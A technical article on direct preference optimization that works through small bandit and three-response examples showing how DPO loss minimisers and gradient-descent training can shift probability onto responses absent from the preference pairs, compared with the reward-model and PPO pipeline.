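# Small bandit and tree examples in which DPO favours responses absent from the preference data

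## Preference data, the DPO loss and the reward-model pipeline

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced it as a simpler substitute for the older procedure of fitting a reward model to the judgements and then running reinforcement learning against it. DPO instead trains the language model directly, with a classification loss on pairs of responses. Those pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest. Training can therefore move probability onto responses that appear in none of the pairs. Researchers study this effect in toy problems with as few as three responses, which are small enough to check by hand.

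### Bandits, policies and preference pairs

The simplest toy problem is a bandit, a single-step decision problem in which an agent picks one option from a finite set and collects a reward. Language generation is a bandit problem if each whole response counts as one option. The policy π(y|x) is then the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) justifies this simplification by noting that appending a token (a word or piece of a word) to a text has only one possible outcome. The set of options is then finite but combinatorially large. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), similarly describes a training environment that presents a customer's prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Toy examples usually fix a single prompt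 and drop x from the notation.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual symbols are y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. To get from labels to rewards one needs a model of how people choose, and nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(y) and that

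P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Song and colleagues object to toy examples in which one response always wins, because no finite gap makes a win certain and such preferences therefore imply an unbounded reward.

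### From the KL-regularised objective to the DPO loss

Both DPO and the older procedure start from one objective. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets its price. The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

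π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The proof starts by writing r(y) as β·log exp(r(y)/β), which lets us move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term and gives J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ). Multiplying and dividing by Z inside that logarithm gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the unique maximiser of J(π).

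Suppose π_ref gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, and β is 0.5. The products π_ref·exp(r/β) are 3.695, 0.300 and 0.544. Their sum is Z = 4.538, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy of 0.814, 0.066 and 0.120. If β is 5 instead, the optimal policy is 0.540, 0.265 and 0.195, which barely differs from π_ref.

DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

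r(y) = β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β·log(π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

DPO then puts a trainable policy π where the unknown π_r stood and maximises the likelihood of the labels. The loss for one pair is

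L = −log σ( β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation also implicitly requires the optimal policy to give the winner a higher probability than the loser. The derivation doesn't need this condition, because the cancellation works whichever probability is higher. But the condition can fail. If β = 1, the reward gap is 1 and the reference policy is ten times likelier to produce the loser, the optimal policy still produces the loser 3.7 times as often as the winner. Their argument is better read as a warning that the loss measures change relative to the reference, so a policy can lower the loss while still ranking the loser first. A condition that does matter for the toy examples is that π_ref(y) > 0 for every response. The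 theorem in *Direct Preference Optimization* that every reward function has a matching policy assumes this, and some of the best-known examples deliberately violate it.

### Which probabilities enter the loss

No third response appears in L. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows this with a vector that has one entry per response: +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everything else. The loss depends on the policy only through the dot product of this vector with log π − log π_ref. The same is true of other direct alignment algorithms, which train on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies a log-sigmoid to the dot product, IPO a squared error and SLiC a hinge.

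The DPO loss constrains other responses only weakly, through the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Suppose the data for the example above compare only the first response with the second. Starting from the optimal policy, we can halve the probability of both and give the remainder to the third. The ratio between the compared responses doesn't change, so the loss stays at 0.313, while the third response's probability rises from 12% to 56%.

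*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) starts from this same restriction to the stored responses. To address it, Sun adds a penalty on the response that the reference model would have generated, and applies it only while the policy still ranks the loser above the winner.

### The reward-model pipeline

The older procedure first fits a reward function r̂ to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), then maximises J with r̂ in place of r. The loss in the first step is the DPO loss with a separate reward function in place of the log-ratios. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and all the pairs from each ranking were used, giving 6 to 36 per prompt. Constants cancel in the reward-model loss too, so OpenAI shifted the fitted scores to make human-written demonstrations average zero.

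The second step usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates on the sample. It estimates each sampled action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and the updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability at sampling time, clipped typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not cap the ratio itself or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Clipping is also relative to the previous round's policy, so only the KL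 penalty ties the policy to π_ref.

PPO trains language models token by token. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the reward model's score is applied at the last token, while every token is penalised by β times the log-ratio between policy and reference. These penalties add up to β times the log-ratio of the whole response. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a mismatch between this token-level procedure and DPO's derivation, which treats the response as a single choice. The mismatch disappears in a one-step bandit, so the two methods can be compared fairly there.

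The remaining difference between DPO and the reward-model pipeline is where the KL penalty applies. KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over responses drawn from π, so estimating it requires fresh samples from the current policy, as Song and colleagues stress. If the policy starts to produce a response that is absent from the pairs, that response turns up in the samples and incurs the penalty. DPO draws no samples, so it constrains the divergence only on responses in the data. The pipeline can still favour absent responses, because no comparison fixes the value of r̂ for a response outside the pairs, and a value that is too high will pull the policy towards that response. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, criticise both methods for treating the fitted reward as exact. Neither method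 includes pessimism, the practice of lowering the estimated value of responses for which there is little data.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Papers on these examples use "out of distribution" for at least three properties of a response: it is absent from the preference pairs, it lies outside the support of the reference policy (π_ref gives it probability zero), or it is bad under the true reward. A response can have one of these properties without the others, and a toy example can include any combination of them.

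Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built a much-cited example with three responses, the third of which is missing from the preference pairs and outside the reference policy's support. In a larger synthetic test from the same paper, a missing response was well within the support, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. One of the constructions by Song and colleagues leaves the best of three responses out of the data, so putting probability on it is desirable.

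"Unseen" is the safer word for a response that appears in no pair for its prompt, because it doesn't imply anything about the response's quality. Being unseen is different from being outside a policy's support, which is the set of responses with positive probability. A softmax policy exponentiates one score (a logit) per response and divides by the sum, so every response has positive probability, however small. The designer of an example has to set any true zero in π_ref by hand. For intermediate cases, researchers use the term coverage and measure it by the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y), where π is the policy of interest and μ is the distribution that produced the data. A policy that gives probability 0.5 to a response with μ(y) = 0.001 has a ratio of 500 at that response.

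### What it means to reward an unseen response

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy π defines an implicit reward for each response y, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Up to the constant β·log Z, this is the reward for which π would be the optimal policy. It is positive exactly when training has raised the probability of y above its reference probability. Saying that DPO "rewards" an unseen response means only that training has raised its probability in this way, since no preference label covers that response.

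The constant requires attention. The table gives the implicit rewards for the running example at the optimal policy and after the halving described above.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Optimal policy | Its implicit reward | Altered policy | Its implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (winner) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.814 | 0.244 | 0.407 | −0.103 |
| Second (loser) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.066 | −0.756 | 0.033 | −1.103 |
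| Third (unseen) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.120 | −0.256 | 0.560 | 0.515 |

At the optimum, every implicit reward is β·log Z = 0.756 below the true reward. The unseen response has a true reward of 0.5 but a negative implicit reward, so the sign of an implicit reward does not indicate a response's quality. Only differences between rewards can be compared. Under the altered policy, the winner's implicit reward is still 1 higher than the loser's, as it should be, but the unseen response's is 0.618 higher than the winner's when it should be 0.5 lower.

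Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, training that lowers both compared responses below their reference probabilities must raise some unseen response above its own. If π_ref(y) is zero and the trained policy gives y any positive probability, both the implicit reward and the KL divergence are infinite.

### Designing a small example

When there are only three possible responses, the policy is just three probabilities, so one can see which responses gained or lost probability. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token responses, so an experimenter can only sample from them. In a small example, one can also work out every policy that minimises the loss and then check which of them gradient descent reaches. Each example requires four choices, and published examples differ on all four.

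The first thing to check is the reference policy, especially whether it gives the unseen response a positive probability. If it gives zero, the closed-form policy does too, whatever finite score the reward model assigns, so the pipeline cannot fail by favouring that response.

If one response wins three of four comparisons with another, the best-fitting reward gap is log 3, about 1.10. If it wins all four, no finite gap minimises the loss, and training can keep widening the gap indefinitely. If each response wins one of two comparisons, the best-fitting gap is zero.

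A tabular policy has a separate logit for each response, so training on the compared responses leaves the other logits unchanged, whereas in a policy with shared parameters it changes them too. Xu and colleagues used small neural networks for their synthetic test; Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used a recurrent network; and Song and colleagues used a linear model with hand-set features. When an unseen response gains probability in a shared-parameter policy, the shared parameters may be as much the cause as the loss.

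Finally, DPO needs a baseline for comparison, which can be the optimum under the true reward, the closed-form solution under a fitted reward, or a PPO run with its sampling noise. The preference pairs don't determine the fitted reward for an unseen response, so that value comes from the reward model's initialization or architecture. For example, a tabular reward model initialized at zero gives the unseen response a reward of zero, which directly affects the result for the reward-model pipeline.

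## Building the smallest example: three responses and one comparison

The counterexample that Xu and colleagues published in 2024 has one prompt, three responses and one preference pair, in which y_1 beats y_2. The reference policy gives y_1 and y_2 a probability of 0.5 each and y_3 a probability of zero.

### The loss and the policies that minimise it

Let a and b be the probabilities that the trained policy gives to y_1 and y_2, which leaves 1 − a − b for y_3. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, and −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)), so the DPO loss becomes

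L = −log σ( β·log(a/0.5) − β·log(b/0.5) ) = log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio b/a, and it approaches its infimum (greatest lower bound) of zero as the ratio approaches zero. Any policy with b = 0 and a > 0 attains the infimum, if we read log 0 as −∞. The table gives the loss of several policies at two values of β.

| Policy (y_1, y_2, y_3) | b/a | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
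|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.1111 | 0.1054 | 0.5893 |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0.9) | 0.1111 | 0.1054 | 0.5893 |
| (0.99, 0.01, 0) | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.4896 |
| (0.1, 0.001, 0.899) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.4892 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues give the policy in the last row as a possible result of DPO. It produces the unseen response nine times in ten, yet its loss is as low as that of a policy that always produces the winner. Something similar happens when the loser's probability isn't exactly zero. The policy (0.1, 0.001, 0.899) has a slightly lower loss than (0.99, 0.01, 0), although it produces the winner only 10% of the time, compared with 99% for the second policy.

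With a smaller β, b/a must fall further to reach the same low loss, but the location of the infimum does not change. To bring the loss down to 0.01, b/a has to fall to about 0.01 when β = 1 and to about 10^(−20) when β = 0.1.

The same holds for an unequal reference policy. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a reference policy that gives the winner 0.4 and the loser 0.1. The loss is log(1 + (4b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser. A loser at 0.001 gives a low loss if the winner is at 0.4, but if the winner has also dropped, to 0.004, the loss is back at its starting value of log 2. The paper describes the loss as lowest when the loser's probability is close to zero, regardless of the winner's, which is nearly right but can fail when the winner's probability is also small.

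Xu and colleagues give the result of the reward-model pipeline as (1, 0, 0), since the reference policy assigns y_3 zero probability, which rules it out. In their conference slides, the example reward model scores the three responses 1, 0 and 10. Even with a score of 10, y_3 gets no probability, because they count any probability on it as an enormous KL penalty.

However, those scores would not lead to exactly (1, 0, 0). With a gap of 1 between y_1 and y_2, the optimal policy is (0.731, 0.269, 0) at β = 1 and gives y_1 a probability of 0.99995 at β = 0.1. The policy is exactly (1, 0, 0) only if the gap is infinite, and a unanimous label pushes the reward model towards such a gap.

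### The pipeline's solutions as a subset of DPO's

The example completes Xu and colleagues' proof of a theorem about two sets of policies. Let Π_PPO be the set of policies obtainable by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then maximising the KL-regularised objective. Let Π_DPO be the set of policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same pairs. The theorem is that Π_PPO is a proper subset of Π_DPO, which means that every policy in Π_PPO minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not in Π_PPO.

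The proof first shows that the two losses have the same minimum. Any policy π defines a reward β·log(π/π_ref), and the reward-model loss of that reward equals the DPO loss of π, so the minimum DPO loss can't be lower than the minimum reward-model loss. It can't be higher either. If a reward function minimises the reward-model loss, the implicit rewards of its optimal policy differ from the original rewards only by a constant, which cancels, so the policy's DPO loss equals the minimum reward-model loss.

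Every policy in Π_PPO is the optimal policy for some reward function that minimises the reward-model loss. By the argument just given, it also minimises the DPO loss, so it belongs to Π_DPO. Xu and colleagues use one example, (0.1, 0, 0.9), to show that Π_DPO also contains policies outside Π_PPO. This policy minimises the DPO loss, but the pipeline can't produce it because π_ref(y_3) = 0.

In the theorem, "PPO" means exact maximisation of the objective, so the result does not cover a PPO run that stops early or samples badly. The word "proper" depends on the zero in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) instead and β = 1. A policy close to (0.1, 0, 0.9) then has an implicit reward of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for y_3 and log(0.1/0.45) = −1.50 for y_1. If a reward model scores y_3 higher than y_1 by the difference, 3.70, and y_2 far below both, the pipeline's optimum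 is that same policy. No comparison in the data contradicts these scores.

The same holds for every policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the reference policy is positive everywhere and the reward model can represent any scores, the two sets are the same, provided that we allow the same infinite limits in both. The theorem is correct, but the strict separation it is often cited for comes from setting one reference probability to zero by hand. With a positive reference policy, any remaining difference must come from how each method selects a solution, including what the reward model predicts for y_3.

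### Contradictory labels

The original example has two separate oddities. The reward gap between y_1 and y_2 is infinite, and the probability of y_3 can be chosen freely. Allowing the labels to disagree makes the gap finite, but the probability of y_3 can still be chosen freely.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) contains an early version of this example. Its method learns from preferences between segments of behaviour in multi-step problems, and reduces to DPO when each segment is one step long. The example has one state and three actions, with comparisons only between the first two. If the first action wins c_1 comparisons and the second wins c_2, the loss is lowest when the fitted gap between them is log(c_1/c_2). When c_1 = c_2, the gap is zero, so the action probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss.

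Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 work on overoptimization, apply the idea to DPO with just two labels, y_1 ≻ y_2 and y_2 ≻ y_1. If the reference policy gives y_1 and y_2 equal probabilities, the average loss is

L = ½·log(1 + (b/a)^β) + ½·log(1 + (a/b)^β).

Its minimum is log 2, or about 0.693, at a = b. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as minimisers, but (0, 0, 1) is one only as a limit. The loss equals log 2 whenever a = b > 0, including at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), but it is undefined at (0, 0, 1), where b/a is 0/0. The condition a = b also depends on the reference policy. If π_ref made y_1 twice as likely as y_2, the minimisers would too.

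Rafailov and colleagues explain this freedom with their comparison vectors, which here are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). A change in the log-probabilities does not affect the loss if its dot product with each vector is zero. Subtracting the same amount from log π(y_1) and log π(y_2) is such a change, and the freed probability can go to y_3. Their general proposition, adapted from *Contrastive Preference Learning*, is that infinitely many minimisers put weight on unseen responses if such a change exists among the compared responses and every prompt has at least one unseen response.

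A single comparison is enough for such a change to exist, though they describe its existence as the harder condition, and one that conflicting preferences can satisfy. Every comparison vector has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so lowering the log-probabilities of all that prompt's compared responses equally never changes the loss. The contradictory label instead keeps the best-fitting gap finite, so that a minimiser exists in the ordinary sense.

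Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a minimiser's probabilities for the responses in the data are scaled by a common factor, and the remaining probability is distributed over the other responses in any way, the result is also a minimiser. For example, scaling (1, 0, 0) by 0.1 and giving the remaining 0.9 to the third response produces (0.1, 0, 0.9), as in the original example.

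The labels don't have to be evenly split. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives y_1 and y_2 equal probability, the loss is lowest at a = 3b if y_1 wins three of four comparisons. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all reach the minimum of 0.562.

Changing the loss function can also keep the gap finite. IPO, as Rafailov and colleagues use it, penalises the squared distance between the implicit reward gap and 1. At β = 1, a single comparison leads to a/b = e ≈ 2.72. The policies (0.731, 0.269, 0) and (0.0731, 0.0269, 0.9) both satisfy this, so IPO, like DPO, does not determine the probability of y_3.

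Removing this freedom requires comparing y_3 with another response. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), DPO has exactly one optimum if the sampling distribution for comparisons and the reference policy both give every response a positive probability. The three-response example of Xu and colleagues breaks both conditions. Suppose instead that the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and y_1 wins three of four comparisons with y_2 and three of four with y_3. The loss is then lowest when a = 3b and a = 3(1 − a − b), so the only optimal policy is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

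### A version with bounded rewards

Song and colleagues agree that DPO can favour unseen responses, but object to how the original example shows it. Besides including a certain win, which implies an unbounded reward, the example allows DPO's implicit rewards to be arbitrarily wrong on responses in the data, since a policy with b = 0 gives y_2 an implicit reward of −∞. Kim and colleagues support the objection by proving that when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, every minimiser of the expected loss gives a positive probability to each response in the data that has a positive reference probability. A policy with b = 0 therefore cannot be a minimiser in that setting.

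How much this matters depends on whether the example describes unlimited data or a small sample. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that real datasets usually contain one preference label per pair of responses, or at most a few. A single label is always unanimous, and if y_1 wins 80% of the time, even five comparisons will all agree about a third of the time. The dataset in the original example is therefore ordinary, and the reward becomes unbounded only when one treats the single label as the true preference probability.

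Song and colleagues nevertheless repair the example so that it survives their objection. They assume that the policy's implicit rewards are accurate, on average, for responses that the reference policy produces. In the simplest case, where the true rewards give Z = 1, the condition is

Σ_y π_ref(y)·( β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) )² ≤ ε.

The DPO loss cannot ensure this, because the constant that cancels in the loss must also be nearly right.

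Their proposition concerns reference policies that lack global coverage. A reference policy has global coverage if some finite C bounds π(y)/π_ref(y) for every policy π and response y, where 0/0 counts as zero. This fails if any response has a reference probability of zero, because a policy that produces that response has an infinite ratio. Song and colleagues prove that for any reference policy without global coverage, some policy satisfies the accuracy condition but has J(π) = −∞, where J is the KL-regularised objective.

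The proof sketch uses three responses. As a numerical example, let π_ref be (0.5, 0.5, 0), β be 1 and the optimal policy be (0.8, 0.2, 0). The true rewards are then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for y_1 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for y_2. Both are finite, and their gap is log 4, so y_1 beats y_2 in 80% of comparisons.

Now let both implicit rewards be too low by 0.1, which satisfies the accuracy condition with ε = 0.01:

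| Response | π_ref | True reward | Optimal policy | Implicit reward after the error | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.8 | 0.370 | 0.724 |
| y_2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.2 | −1.016 | 0.181 |
| y_3 | 0 | any finite value | 0 | infinite | 0.095 |

The error multiplies the probabilities of y_1 and y_2 by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, which leaves 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095 for y_3. The KL divergence contains the term 0.095·log(0.095/0), so it is infinite, and J = −∞. The gap between the two implicit rewards is still log 4, so if y_1 wins exactly 80% of the comparisons in the data, the altered policy reaches the minimum DPO loss of 0.500, as the optimal policy does.

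The common error can only be negative in this example, because if both implicit rewards were 0.1 too high, y_1 and y_2 would need a total probability of 1.105. The probability that y_3 gains depends strongly on β, because an error of −0.1 lowers the log-probabilities of y_1 and y_2 by 0.1/β. At β = 0.1, with the rewards rescaled to keep the same optimal policy, y_3 would receive a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

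The penalty is infinite, again, only because of an exact zero: the reference policy gives y_3 no probability at all. Had it given y_3 a probability of one in a million, the altered policy's KL divergence would have been only about 1.2, and at one in a trillion about 2.5. Song and colleagues also concede that the reward-model pipeline would fail on their example if the fitted reward for y_3 were unbounded, and they rule this out by assumption.

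### The zero in the reference policy

Both Xu and colleagues and Song and colleagues thus rely on π_ref(y_3) = 0, although DPO's derivation assumes π_ref(y_3) > 0. Before training, the implicit reward of y_3 is β·log(0/0), which is undefined. Someone who codes the example may never notice this, because the loss doesn't evaluate y_3. The problem appears when they add y_3 to a comparison or log the KL divergence.

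A more damaging objection is that DPO training leaves an unseen response at zero probability if the reference model gives it zero probability. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They attribute to Xu and colleagues the claim that DPO does not guarantee this result, and call that claim false.

The proof takes one line once one has their formula for the change in a response's probability during training:

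Δπ(y_i) = γ·π(y_i)·( w_i − Σ_j w_j·π(y_j) ).

Here γ combines the learning rate with the size of the gradients. The weight w_i is a sum with one term for each comparison involving y_i, positive if y_i won and negative if it lost. Each term is larger when the policy fits that comparison's label badly. Because π(y_i) multiplies the rest of the update, a response that starts with zero probability has Δπ(y_i) = 0 and stays at zero.

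In the three-response example, training normally starts from the reference policy (0.5, 0.5, 0). At β = 1, the weights are then 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the weighted sum is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The first update raises y_1 by 0.25γ, lowers y_2 by the same amount and leaves y_3 unchanged. Because y_3 stays at zero, a tabular policy can only move probability from y_2 to y_1, so it approaches (1, 0, 0), the policy Xu and colleagues report for PPO.

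To derive the formula, Ma and colleagues assume that the gradients of different logits are similar in size and nearly orthogonal. The conclusion about zeros doesn't depend on either assumption, because under a softmax the derivative of a response's probability with respect to any logit is proportional to that probability, and so is zero when the probability is zero. The conclusion does require training to start with zero probability on the response. A softmax can represent an exact zero only with a logit of −∞, which in practice means masking the response. If the experimenter masks y_3 in the reference policy but not in the policy being trained, training begins with some probability on y_3 and the theorem no longer applies.

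Ma and colleagues' theorem shows that ordinary DPO training, started from (0.5, 0.5, 0), cannot arrive at (0.1, 0, 0.9) or at the repaired example's (0.724, 0.181, 0.095). Xu and colleagues call (0.1, 0, 0.9) "a solution found by DPO", which can be read as saying that training reaches it. But their theorem defines Π_DPO as the policies that minimise the loss, and (0.1, 0, 0.9) is still one of them. Ma and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it only limits what gradient descent can reach from the reference policy.

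Their result also doesn't protect a language model, because its softmax gives every response a positive probability. Even a tiny π(y_3) can grow under the formula whenever the weighted sum is negative.

The point about the loss doesn't depend on the zero. Fisch and colleagues consider a tabular policy, a reference policy that is positive everywhere, and a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. They prove that a policy is a global minimiser of the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of the losers goes to zero while every winner keeps a positive probability. Any positive probability is enough for each winner, so nearly all the probability can sit on unseen responses. This holds for every β > 0. They note that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss, though there are many of these and only some are bad.

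The example needs neither the zero nor the unanimous label. Let the reference policy be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), let β = 1, and let y_1 win three of four comparisons with y_2. The policies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both attain the minimum loss of 0.562. All their implicit rewards are finite, and their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.10 and 1.39. The starting point and the way the parameters connect the three responses determine which minimiser training reaches.

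## Training the three-response example by gradient descent

The DPO loss for y_1 ≻ y_2 has many minimisers, but gradient descent from a given starting point can approach only one of them. For a tabular policy, a short derivation gives the whole training path.

Let s_1, s_2 and s_3 be the logits. The softmax's denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, which leaves log π(y_1) − log π(y_2) = s_1 − s_2. Writing d for the same difference under the reference policy, the loss is

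L = −log σ(z), where z = β·(s_1 − s_2 − d).

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), so

∂L/∂s_1 = −β·σ(−z), ∂L/∂s_2 = +β·σ(−z), ∂L/∂s_3 = 0.

Every step raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the unseen response's logit alone. If training starts from the reference probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3, and c is the total rise in s_1 so far, the policy is

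π = (p_1·e^c, p_2·e^(−c), p_3) / N, where N = p_1·e^c + p_2·e^(−c) + p_3.

The numerator of y_3's probability never changes, so that probability changes only when N does. N shrinks while the loser is more likely than the winner and grows once the winner is more likely, so y_3 gains probability only while the loser is more likely. The winner's probability rises at every step and the loser's falls. As c grows, the policy approaches (1, 0, 0) from any start that gives y_1 a positive probability, so training never ends at the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) of Xu and colleagues.

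Momentum and the Adam optimiser don't change this path, because the gradients for s_1 and s_2 are always equal and opposite and the gradient for s_3 is always zero. Weight decay changes the path because it shrinks all three logits.

### Three starting policies

When training starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the probability of y_3 falls throughout. It is 0.245 at c = 1, 0.117 at c = 2 and 0.047 at c = 3. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 40, 290 and 2,040 steps to reach these values of c.

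From (0.5, 0.5, 0), y_3 stays at zero, as Ma and colleagues' theorem requires.

The starting distribution (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) heavily favours the losing response, and here the probability of y_3 does rise for a while. The table uses the same β and learning rate.

| Step (approximate) | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.693 |
| 13 | 0.122 | 0.805 | 0.074 | 0.313 |
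| 100 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| 1,640 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 14,900 | 0.976 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The probability of the unseen response peaks at p_3/(p_3 + 2√(p_1·p_2)), or 0.105, when y_1 and y_2 are equally likely. It returns to 0.05 when the winner and loser have swapped probabilities, which takes about sixteen times as long as the rise. By the peak, the loss has fallen by more than 90%.

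The unseen response's probability can peak much higher if the winner starts rare. Suppose the initial probabilities are 10^(−6) for the winner y_1, 0.9 for the loser y_2 and the remaining 0.1 for the unseen response y_3, with β = 0.1. The loser's probability then falls long before the winner's becomes large. The probability of y_3 passes 50% after about 500 steps, peaks at 98% after about 2,150 and stays above 50% until about step 5,650. A run stopped while y_3 is above 50% would look like a severe failure of DPO, although it would eventually converge on the winner if training continued.

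In a tabular policy, one gradient step leaves the logit of any response outside the data unchanged, but it can change the response's probability. The first step from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), for example, raises the probability of y_3 to 0.052. A theorem by Kim and colleagues, which states that one step leaves this probability unchanged, therefore needs to be restricted to the logit.

### A lasting rise

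The rise becomes permanent if training has a reason to stop early on the path, and disagreement among the labels provides one. Suppose y_1 wins 70% of its comparisons with y_2. The average gradient for s_1 becomes −β·(0.7 − σ(z)), with the opposite sign for s_2, and it vanishes when σ(z) = 0.7. Since z = 2βc when training starts from the reference policy, training settles at

c = log(0.7/0.3) / (2β).

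With β = 0.5, c is 0.847 and e^c is 7/3. For starting probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the three numerators are 0.117, 0.386 and 0.050, and dividing by their sum gives (0.211, 0.698, 0.091). The third response appears in no comparison, yet its probability has risen by 81%, and further training will not reverse the increase.

The policy (0.221, 0.729, 0.050), in which y_3 keeps its starting probability, has the same loss. Gradient descent doesn't reach this policy because it changes the logits only along the direction (1, −1, 0), so it ends at the minimiser whose logits are closest to the starting ones. Sampling the comparisons in small batches makes the policy move back and forth along the path but can't move it off the path.

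A lower β does not make the problem worse here. At β = 0.1 the same labels give c = 4.24, and by that point on the path y_3 has fallen to 0.014. In general, if the winner wins a fraction w of comparisons (more than half), y_3 ends above its starting probability exactly when log(w/(1 − w)) is less than 2β·log(p_2/p_1). This requires the reference policy to prefer the loser, and either fairly mixed labels or a fairly large β. So a large β, which is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, can leave the probability of an unseen response permanently raised.

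### Unanimous labels and early stopping

If y_1 wins every comparison, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, makes this its main criticism of DPO. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever β is. The KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty, and at certainty it has no effect on the ratio between the two responses.

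In their view, the reward-model pipeline suffers less because reward models underfit in practice, often through deliberate regularisation. Underfitting keeps the rewards finite, and DPO lacks this safeguard.

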